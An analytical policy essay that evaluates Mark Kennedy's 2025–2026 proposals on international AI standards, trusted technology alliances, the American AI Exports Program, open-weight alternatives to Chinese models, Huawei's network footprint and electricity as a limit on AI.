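At Harvard in April 2025, Kennedy said that the answer to Europe's rules was "not regulatory convergence, but interoperability". Countries would keep different laws but make sure their systems can work together securely. They might, for example, accept each other's safety tests so that companies would not have to repeat them in every market. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) supports this idea, finding that different institutions can achieve similar results. The EU tries to reduce bias through legal compliance, while Southeast Asian countries use voluntary standards and notices to users.

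By September, in *Different Histories, Different Rules*, Kennedy (2025) was asking the United States and the EU to converge on "strategic essentials", including data flows and standards for tracing AI content, though he accepted that they would never agree on every rule. This refinement is sensible because interoperability requires some identical specifications. For example, a European platform can read an American company's AI label only if both use the same format.

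Europe has since moved somewhat in his direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to make its digital rules less burdensome for business. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* criticizes the package as deregulation that would weaken the definition of personal data and widen exemptions for AI training.

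European standards officials, however, continue to work with China. The chair of Europe's AI standards committee spoke at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC (2026), the partnership of European standards organizations that the committee belongs to, said this reinforced its engagement with China. Kennedy's plan for democracies to lead together depends on European partners who see value in working with both the United States and China.

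### Standards through installed systems

Since late 2025, Kennedy has emphasized a different way that standards spread. In December, *Securing the World's Digital Arteries* (Kennedy, 2025) argued that whoever builds a country's basic digital systems sets the defaults for everything added later, including how people prove their identity and how networks keep records. Replacing those systems can cost so much that the defaults last for decades. In April 2026, *America Just Entered the AI Systems Race* (Kennedy, 2026) applied this argument to AI, predicting that the country whose AI stack governments and businesses use every day will shape standards.

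His main example, the 5G mobile network, only partly supports this. Huawei sold equipment to much of the world, but built it to the same international 5G standards as its European competitors Ericsson and Nokia, so its sales did not give China a separate standard. Kennedy is most convincing about the risks that a common standard leaves open to a supplier's influence, such as who can see the data and who controls software updates.

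If he is right about installed systems, winning customers matters more than winning committee seats. A Chinese design could then spread without the ITU's approval, and an American standard could fail because nobody can afford the products that use it.

### What became of the proposals

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for making American AI "the gold standard for AI worldwide" (quoted in Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack*) and for promoting technical standards that resist authoritarian influence. It also recommended research on interpretability and control, but did not propose mandatory shutdown mechanisms or a power to suspend unsafe systems. The overlap with Kennedy's submission is weak evidence of his influence, because the White House received more than 10,000 responses to its request.

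The Commerce Department kept the institute that Kennedy wanted as lead evaluator but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its parent agency, NIST, began a project on standards for AI agents on February 17, 2026, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026).

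Two months after the Action Plan, Kennedy (2025) wrote in *Answering Today's Biggest Digital Questions* that federal AI guidance imposed "no binding requirements on private actors". He called both the American and the European instincts on regulation "defensible". The essay compares the two systems but does not discuss his earlier shutdown and suspension proposals.

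## April 2025 to late 2026: alliances, AI exports and electricity

In his Harvard speech of April 22, 2025, three weeks before Washington abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, Kennedy said that digital technology was splitting into an American system and a Chinese one. He argued that no third power can match the United States and China because only they have leading models, advanced compute and global cloud companies. He cited the view of Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, that countries can no longer participate fully in both systems.

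He proposed five steps for American "AI diplomacy":

1. Build an alliance of trusted countries.
2. Let more countries earn access to American chips and models.
3. Explore a trusted open-weight model as an alternative to China's.
4. Help emerging markets build shared AI infrastructure.
5. Make AI part of trade, foreign and development policy.

The evidence on computing power supports Kennedy's point about scale. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But a country can use technology from a supplier that does not match the two leaders. The French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, The Next Web reported.

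Kennedy has since softened the idea that countries must choose. In April 2026, he wrote that many countries already run networks with parts the United States does not trust. He wanted American AI systems designed to work safely there, because waiting for perfect conditions would leave those markets to other suppliers.

### Who belongs to the alliance and what they share

At Harvard, Kennedy named Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union as the core of the alliance. He also wanted closer ties with India and with what he called rising powers, such as Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. His web page *Trusted Technology Alliances* describes the members as "democratic and trusted nations and institutions". Vietnam is a one-party communist state, so Kennedy evidently does not require a trusted country to be a democracy.

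In December 2025, Kennedy explained to the Commerce Department how a country might earn that trust. In *America AI Exports Program Comments* (Kennedy, 2025), he suggested judging governments on their cybersecurity, the integrity of their procurement, cooperation on export controls, protection of intellectual property and whether outsiders can audit their rules. Countries that did well would get faster export licenses, priority in financing, technical help and simpler paperwork.

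These criteria are sensible, but without thresholds two officials could apply them to the same country and disagree. They might disagree about Brazil, for example, which Kennedy wants as a partner but which is among the five countries the Commerce Department singled out over chip diversion.

Members would coordinate their technical standards and export controls, run joint research and procurement, and develop common approaches to AI safety. In Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, Kennedy wants the United States and its partners to invest together in cloud services and compute, train local workers and help countries set their own data rules. He has not estimated the cost or proposed how to divide it.

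Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to make supply chains more resilient, is the closest thing in current US policy to Kennedy's proposed alliance. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The United States and nine partners have since signed a declaration on AI supply chains, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raised the question of how Washington would finance a proposed $250 million fund. Pax Silica covers much less than Kennedy's alliance, which would also share compute.

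### An American alternative to DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap, capable open-weight model. Kennedy told his Harvard audience that the company advertised openness while tying users to censored data and Chinese infrastructure. He noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had urged the United States to back an open alternative, and he suggested Meta's Llama models as a foundation. Kennedy was more cautious and asked only that America "explore" whether open models with safety guardrails could serve trusted partners.

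His description fits DeepSeek's app better than its model. The app sends what users type to servers in China. People who download the model can run it on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek, and can retrain it to remove some of the censorship. Political bias from the original training may remain, and users still depend on DeepSeek for the next version.

By April 2026, Kennedy considered open-weight models central to the competition. He argued that most countries do not need the most advanced model, and that mid-tier and open-weight models that come with practical help will determine what emerging markets adopt. *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* (Kennedy, Botting and Kucik, 2026) reports that a participant at the Wahba initiative's June 2026 roundtable warned that researchers in allied countries were turning to free Chinese models because no trusted alternative was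 available at the same cost.

American companies have released open-weight models since the Harvard speech, including two from OpenAI in August 2025, but China still leads. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index on December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 1, Amazon had released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Rundown AI reported that Kimi was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo is close to what Kennedy asked for, a cheap American model that other countries can run themselves, but Amazon released it more than a year and a half after his speech.

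### How the Digital Silk Road wins contracts

Kennedy's proposals for selling AI abroad respond to the Digital Silk Road, which China launched in 2015. Beijing has signed technology agreements with more than 80 countries under it, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes the program as a central channel through which Beijing now offers AI as well as networks.

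In *Securing the World's Digital Arteries*, Kennedy explains that Chinese bids to build networks and data centers are attractive because they can offer governments equipment, construction, training and a cheap loan in one package. Chinese companies will also accept a lower profit because Beijing values the influence. A government buying from American companies may have to find the supplier, builder and lender separately, and wait for each.

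Kenya is an example of how one contract can lead to others. Huawei began its first African project, a mobile network, there in 1998. It is now the main supplier to Safaricom, the country's largest phone company, and with Chinese state support, the relationship has expanded to fiber-optic cables, smart cities and data center plans. CNAS (2025) found that these growing ties helped Chinese companies learn the local regulations and win important bids. The investment benefited many Kenyans but also led to allegations of corruption.

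### What is documented and what Kennedy infers

Kennedy fears that China could use such systems to watch other countries or pressure them, for example by delaying an upgrade during a dispute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese supplier would find it hard to refuse a demand for data.

Evidence that Beijing has collected data this way is scarcer, and Kennedy's essay gives no examples. The best-known allegation concerns the Chinese-built headquarters of the African Union in Ethiopia. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the African Union's leadership denied it.

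He goes further, writing that traffic patterns from these networks "increasingly train the next generation of artificial intelligence". Traffic patterns are valuable to an intelligence service because they show who contacts whom and when. But developers train language models mainly on text, code and images, and Kennedy offers no evidence that Huawei's network equipment supplies training data to anyone. A phone company normally runs its own network, so Huawei would also need access through maintenance, software updates or a hidden channel to collect the data.

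Kennedy puts Huawei's share of the world market at about one-third and estimates that it approaches one-half outside the American alliance. The second figure is plausible if the allied countries, where Huawei sells little, make up about a third of the market. He concludes that nearly 85 percent of the world's population lives on networks where Huawei is "deeply embedded". The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 14 percent of the world's people, so he seems to have counted everyone else, including 1.4 billion people in China. But a half share of equipment sales does not show that every network in those countries relies on Huawei.

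In *The Scanning Empire*, an article with a foreword by Kennedy, Thome makes a similar leap. She argues that by building its technology into the world's infrastructure, China is positioning itself to control flows of goods, data and even military logistics. The spread of Chinese equipment makes such control possible but does not prove that China intends it.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to offer foreign buyers a package that could compete with China's. Companies form consortia, each of which offers a complete AI stack. American diplomats present the approved packages to foreign governments to choose from. The consortia also get priority when they apply for export licenses and federal financing.

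In his December 2025 comments, Kennedy asked the Commerce Department to define the stack more broadly, because a government can't use a data center that lacks reliable electricity or a fast connection. He wanted the program to judge allied companies by their security and openness to audits, whatever their nationality. He argued that local and allied suppliers would provide much of a successful project, and that excluding them would lose sales. He also wanted consortia to show how a buyer could replace one part of a package without replacing the rest.

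The U.S. Department of Commerce followed some of this advice, judging by its description in *AI Consortia* and GPPi's account of the rules.

| Kennedy's advice | The program's rules and choices |
|---|---|
| Count power and telecom as part of the stack | Five layers; the hardware layer lists data centers and networking equipment but not electricity or telecom networks |
| Admit allied companies by standard, not nationality | Allied companies can join, but at least 51 percent of hardware value must be American, and Americans must own and control the model's developer |
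| Let buyers take parts of a package | Standing consortia must offer all five layers; groups formed for a particular deal can offer fewer |
| Finance quickly and predictably | Priority referrals for federal financing |
| Avoid choosing too few consortia | 33 chosen in the first round |

The nationality rules have exceptions. A foreign "national champion" can lead on hardware or models in its home country, so Mistral could supply the model in a package for France. According to Pillsbury, an open-weight model can also meet the ownership rule if an American-controlled company installs, adapts, secures and supports it. Chinese models remain excluded. Kennedy's approach would make it easier for Mistral to supply a package for a country such as Morocco.

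Kennedy also wanted the government to set the criteria and leave companies to form the consortia and find customers. A different proposal, published in Just Security, called for deals built around a particular buyer, with the government shaping the strategy and helping to identify customers. That might direct more effort toward countries where China is competing, but it would give officials more of the choices Kennedy wants to leave to industry.

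### Results by December 2026

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported in March that delays and confusion had affected the program's rollout. Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30 and submitted 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

Commerce official David Fogel said the program's 78 applications were three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026), which also reported officials' concerns about staff shortages. But GPPi noted that former Commerce officials had told Politico the number was far lower than expected.

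The Wahba initiative sided with Fogel. *Give the AI Export Program What It Needs to Win* calls the 78 proposals "a remarkable show of private-sector readiness". The NYU Development Research Institute lists Tatsuya Terazawa, a former senior official in Japan's economy ministry, and Mark Kennedy directly above the piece, so they are probably its authors.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. They are led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and some companies lead more than one. The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration calls AI "Super Intelligence". A second track, for groups formed around a single deal, opened for applications on November 30, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

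Kennedy wrote that the program's success "will be determined by whether it wins installations". It has not yet shown results by that measure. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) pointed out that being chosen gives a consortium government support but no export contract. Washington also agreed in November to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), but permission to export chips does not by itself produce a working data center. The government took almost 16 months to get from the executive order to the first approved packages, much slower than Kennedy thinks is necessary to compete with China.

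Even a large number of installations would be hard to interpret, because Microsoft, for example, might have sold the same cloud services without the program. GPPi reports that analysts doubt companies need the help, since their sales channels abroad already seem to work well. A better measure would count only installations where a Chinese bid was a serious alternative, or where the buyer could not have paid without American financing.

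### Buyers' fear of dependence on Washington

Countries may worry about relying on Washington as well as Beijing. GPPi warns that the United States could withhold restricted technology unless a country buys the rest of the stack from American companies, or use access as leverage in trade talks. In *Trusted Interdependence and Operational Sovereignty*, Kennedy (2026) called concerns about dependence on foreign-controlled systems legitimate and mentioned the fear of a "kill switch". But he warned that if every democracy built its own cloud and wrote its own standards, their systems would cost more and fail to reach the scale needed to compete with China. He wanted a middle ground and asked the roundtable what safeguards that would require.

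That month, the Trump administration gave buyers a concrete reason to worry by imposing export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model in a dispute over its safety. Anthropic withdrew the model entirely. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the decision showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the export program, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. The White House said it was balancing innovation and national security, and it later lifted the controls. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the episode might be a one-off but expected companies to plan for losing part of their stack without warning.

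Companies submitted 78 proposals by the end of June despite the controls. The controls may affect buyers more seriously, since a hospital or ministry that builds its services on an American model has to consider whether it will still have access next year.

The November license requirements for Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries took effect three days after the Commerce Department named the consortia. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia among the likely targets of the export program, so the department is now promoting American AI to some of the countries it suspects of leaking chips.

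Technical safeguards can ease only part of the concern. IFP, a think tank, recommends building data centers in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Neither would stop the US government from ordering a company to end support or refusing to license replacement chips. Even then, an open-weight model on machines the buyer already owns would keep running, at least until the machines wore out.

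Kennedy's advice to avoid lock-in would help too, but it weakens his own case for the program, which rests on installed systems being costly to replace. If buyers can easily replace American parts, a Chinese company can come back later with a cheaper offer. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the United States should instead create lasting dependence on its technology. Kennedy's version is easier to sell to a wary government, but it gives the United States less certain influence afterward.

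### Electricity as the limit on AI

Kennedy's request to include power in the stack grew into a larger argument in February 2026. *AI Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (Kennedy, 2026) argued that the main limits on AI now lie outside the models, in power grids, chip factories, permits and finance. A company can copy software instantly but needs years to build a transmission line. He called this a narrow observation, not a theory of geopolitical rivalry.

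By June, Kennedy (2026) was predicting in *Power Is the First AI Policy* that the countries able to generate, deliver and finance enough electricity would win the AI race, regardless of who had the best model. He wrote that the wait for transformers, which convert electricity to the voltages that the grid and data centers need, had grown from about two years to four or five, and that nearly half of the American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

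The Carnegie Endowment agrees that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing American construction. But electricity alone cannot be decisive, because China generates more than twice as much as the United States, yet chips remain a limit there and it still trails in advanced compute.

Three of his supporting figures vary in quality:

- **World demand:** Kennedy wrote that data centers would use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026, more than Japan uses in total. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2024* gave that as the high end of a range that included cryptocurrency mining, with a central estimate of just over 800. A year later, in *Energy and AI*, the agency expected data centers to reach only about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.
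- **American demand:** He correctly reported a government estimate that data centers could use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, compared with 4.4 percent in 2023. He left out the low end of the forecast, 6.7 percent, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report.
- **Ohio:** He wrote that the utility AEP Ohio had paused all new data center connections. This seems to refer to a moratorium that began in 2023 and covered central Ohio. State regulators cleared the way to end it in July 2025 by approving rates that make large data centers pay for most of the power capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.

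The Ohio case also supports Kennedy's argument that developers should tell communities who will pay for grid upgrades, how much water a data center will use and what jobs and taxes it will bring. He warns that without this disclosure, anger over electricity bills could slow AI more than regulation does. After the new rates took effect, connection requests in AEP Ohio's territory fell by more than half, which suggests that many developers had been reserving power they might never need.

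Kennedy also proposes an AI power compact among the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and other partners. They would agree on standards for trusted data centers, cooperate on nuclear energy and finance power for AI in partner countries. They would also share ways for data centers to cut or shift their electricity use when the grid is under strain.

The hardest part would be rebuilding the supply of transformers and other electrical equipment outside China, the largest producer. Avoiding Chinese equipment before new factories open would lengthen the waits Kennedy complains about. The members would also compete with one another for scarce transformers, and his outline has no rule for who gets them first.
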